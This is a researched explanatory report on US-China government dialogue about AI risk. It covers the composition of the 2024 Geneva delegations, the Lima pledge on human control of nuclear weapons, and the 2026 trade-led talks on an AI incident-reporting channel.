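The only agreement on AI that Biden and Xi reached came from a separate negotiation. The United States had committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, a State Department official publicly urged China to do the same, according to RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024).

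Many experts thought this would be an easy place to start. Matt Sheehan told Axios in February that such a promise was "not a huge sacrifice", and the Chinese and American participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had already agreed on the principle. Zhao told Han that Chinese policy experts supported it too, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. The Japan Times reported that both delegations in Geneva stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its readout.

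Biden and Xi finally agreed on the principle in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a document with similar language in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside."

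Sullivan later wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiation began at or before the Woodside summit and continued throughout the preparations for Geneva. He probably negotiated it in his meetings with Wang, since Biden's aides had expected him to keep raising the subject with Wang. This would explain why the official on the 10 May call declined to discuss a nuclear pledge, though no official has confirmed it.

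In his 2026 essay, Sullivan gives two reasons for the slow progress. The Chinese were skeptical in general of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though some later descriptions of it are broader. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would include systems that detect an attack or pass on orders. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing a machine the decision to use nuclear weapons. He called the principle a place to start. McGuire supported it but doubts that it can serve as a model for other agreements, because he knows of no other military use of AI that both governments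 would willingly give up.

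## Who was sent to Geneva, and how were the delegations put together?

Both governments chose mid-level officials for the talks. The Woodside readouts had left open whether scientists, diplomats or ministers would take part. Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one. In their statements on the meeting, the two governments named only these three and did not give the size of either team, so outsiders know the other delegates mainly by the ministries that sent them.

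### The three leaders

Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. A senior director runs one of the NSC's offices and tries to get government departments to agree on policy in its field. He was also a special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three senior ranks on the White House staff. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. His office, which Blinken had set up in early 2023, handled diplomacy on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.

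Yang was director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs. AI was a small part of his job, which was to manage daily relations with the United States on every subject, including Taiwan and tariffs, as well as relations with Canada, Australia and their neighbors.

The two governments have no common scale of ranks, but the delegation leaders were roughly equal. In April, Yang had received Sarah Beran, an NSC senior director like Chhabra, in Beijing. The AP news agency overstated the three leaders' rank when it called them "top envoys", since all of them were well below Sullivan, Blinken and Wang. Officials at this level can explain their government's policy and report back on what they hear, but they can't agree to give up something like the chip controls.

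The two men the Americans chose worked on technology, while Yang handled China's relations with the United States. This suggests that Washington saw the meeting as a discussion of a technology and its dangers, while Beijing saw it as one more part of a difficult relationship. That would help explain why the Chinese side brought up export controls, since complaining about American policy was a routine part of Yang's job. But neither government has explained its choice, and Beijing may also have picked a diplomat to avoid choosing between the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

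The Americans may have been disappointed in Beijing's choice of delegates. In its announcement of 13 May, the White House wrote that Biden and Xi had "noted the need to address the risks" of advanced AI systems. Two days later, after the talks, it wrote that the presidents had affirmed the need to convene "government experts" for this purpose. Biden had spoken of experts at his Woodside news conference, but the readout of the summit had promised only government talks. The new wording could be an indirect complaint about Beijing's delegation, or a drafter may have remembered Biden's phrase.

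### Commerce came, Defense did not

The American delegation included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. One Commerce bureau wrote and enforced the export controls, while another of the department's agencies housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which was developing tests for advanced models. The White House did not say which part of Commerce the officials came from. An export control official could have answered the Chinese complaints about chips, and someone from the institute could have explained how the Americans planned to test models.

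The White House did not list the Defense Department in its delegation, although American officials had said beforehand that military uses of AI might come up. Chhabra's portfolio included national security, so he could have discussed them in general terms. But without anyone from the Pentagon, the delegation would have struggled to discuss how the armed forces test a weapon or who may authorize its use. China's defense ministry isn't on the published Chinese list either. Gupta had wondered before the talks who could represent the two sides on military AI, and the lists don't show anyone in that role. The two militaries had their own channels, but nothing in the published accounts of those meetings shows that they discussed AI.

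### From two Chinese bodies to six

On the day of the talks, Han reported that representatives of the Foreign Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, would attend. She did not name her source, but the American officials are the most likely one, since much of her article is based on their briefing. The next day the White House listed six Chinese bodies.

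| Chinese body | What it does | Named before the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Negotiates on AI with other governments and at the United Nations | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy, including investment in data centers and computing power | Yes |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans and funds research, and oversees research ethics | No |
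| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates algorithms and online content, and reviews chatbots before their public release | No |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the electronics, software and telecom industries and helps set their technical standards | No |
| Office of the Central Commission for Foreign Affairs | Coordinates foreign policy for the Communist Party's leaders | No |

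The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the list. According to its account, reported in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Yang, Center and Chhabra co-chaired the meeting. The account lists the other five Chinese bodies in the same order as the White House statement does, so the Americans probably copied a delegation list that the Chinese had given them. Neither statement gives the date they received it.

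Beijing may have added four bodies at the last minute. Or all six may have been planning to go, and the Americans knew of only two or thought only two worth mentioning. The second explanation would need less coordination in Beijing, since it would have been hard to get four more bodies to agree on delegates and a common position over a weekend. Either way, the Americans seem to have told reporters little about the people they were about to meet, even though the two governments had been discussing the agenda for months.

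According to the longer list, the two rivals over AI policy, the Cyberspace Administration and the science ministry, both sent representatives to Geneva. Wang Yi headed two of the six bodies, the Foreign Ministry and the party's foreign affairs office, so he kept control of the delegation without going himself.

### Technical experts against diplomats?

Singer, who runs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, wrote in May 2026 that the American side had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks "while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts" who wanted the export controls lifted. McGuire gives nearly the same account, which has become the usual explanation for why the meeting went badly.

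Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with AI at home: the planning commission, the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. All four were among the seven agencies that issued China's rules on generative AI in July 2023, and the United States had no comparable law. Their staff had spent years on algorithm registers, security reviews and technical standards. Judging by that experience, they knew at least as much about regulating AI as the Americans did.

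The American leaders were not obviously technical either. Chhabra and Center held policy posts, which do not require a background in computer science. The only other American delegate identified so far, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the State Department. "Technical experts" may fairly describe other people on the team, especially if Commerce sent someone who tested models. It may also just mean that the Americans specialized in technology policy and had prepared to discuss models in detail.

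Still, it is hard to infer a delegate's expertise from their ministry. Chinese ministries have their own international departments, whose staff handle foreign meetings and are often closer to diplomats than to engineers. The Cyberspace Administration could have sent someone who reviews chatbots or someone who arranges visits. Even a delegation full of specialists might have left most of the talking to Yang. In formal meetings between governments, Chinese officials usually keep to positions that their side has cleared in advance, so a regulator would probably have been reluctant to speculate about runaway AI in front of the party's foreign affairs office.

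Singer does not say where he got his description. He organizes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, so he may well have heard it from people who attended the meeting. The four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times gave a similar account, but it also mostly reflects the American experience of the meeting. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the exchange "professional", which at least suggests that it wanted its team to be seen as competent.

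Singer is probably right about who led the two sides and what they had come to discuss, but his claim is weaker as a description of everyone who attended. Neither government has published the delegates' names or a record of who spoke, and both would be needed to settle the question. Anyone planning another round could ask China to send specialists if it sent none to Geneva. If specialists did attend but weren't allowed to speak freely, changing the delegates would change little.

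### Why Geneva?

The two governments' statements on the talks do not explain the choice of Geneva, and AP found no clear reason at the time. Meeting in neutral Switzerland did mean that neither side had to host the other and that they did not have to decide who would travel first. Sullivan and Wang had also often met in third countries.

Geneva's convenience as neutral ground is enough to explain why the talks were held there. The city may also have appealed to the Chinese because Beijing wanted the United Nations to lead on AI, and several UN agencies have their headquarters there. AP noted that an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran one of them, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and that her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese, so both countries knew it well. But the envoys met in a hotel, not at the UN, and there is no sign that the ITU had any part in the talks.

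### In 2026, the trade negotiators took over

When the two governments tried again under President Trump, they used very different people. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement on new AI talks, but that the governments had announced few details by July. The subject then went to the officials already negotiating over tariffs.

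On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda, along with a trade truce that was about to expire and China's exports of critical minerals. Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, they did not discuss export controls on chips. The technology officials and diplomats of 2024 had discussed chips, but the trade officials apparently did not, although they would have been the natural people to argue about them.

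Four days later China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" and that follow-up work would continue through it, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry had not been on the Geneva list.

Trump and Xi approved the results that same week in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are much more alike than the Woodside readouts were. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after the Trump administration's name for AI, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives the date as "in November 2026".

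The higher rank of the negotiators probably helped. A vice premier and a treasury secretary can settle things that Yang, Chhabra and Center could only report to their governments. But both governments had become more worried about AI since April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed what Chow calls "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities", so the choice of negotiators can't explain the whole difference.

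It is less clear who was supposed to run the November round. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, as 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported. The Foreign Ministry had been in charge in 2024. Mao's answer suggests that it no longer was, and the Commerce Ministry's September statement makes the trade team the most likely successor, but no Chinese official confirmed this.

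Much of the substance was also unsettled. A person on the Chinese negotiating side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides would take up specific problems in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the two sides begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly. A week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

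Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which goes further than the nuclear statement Biden and Xi made in Lima. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a separate meeting of officials on AI. On 24 November, Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for that month. It remains unclear whether the officials held the dialogue and, if so, who led it.
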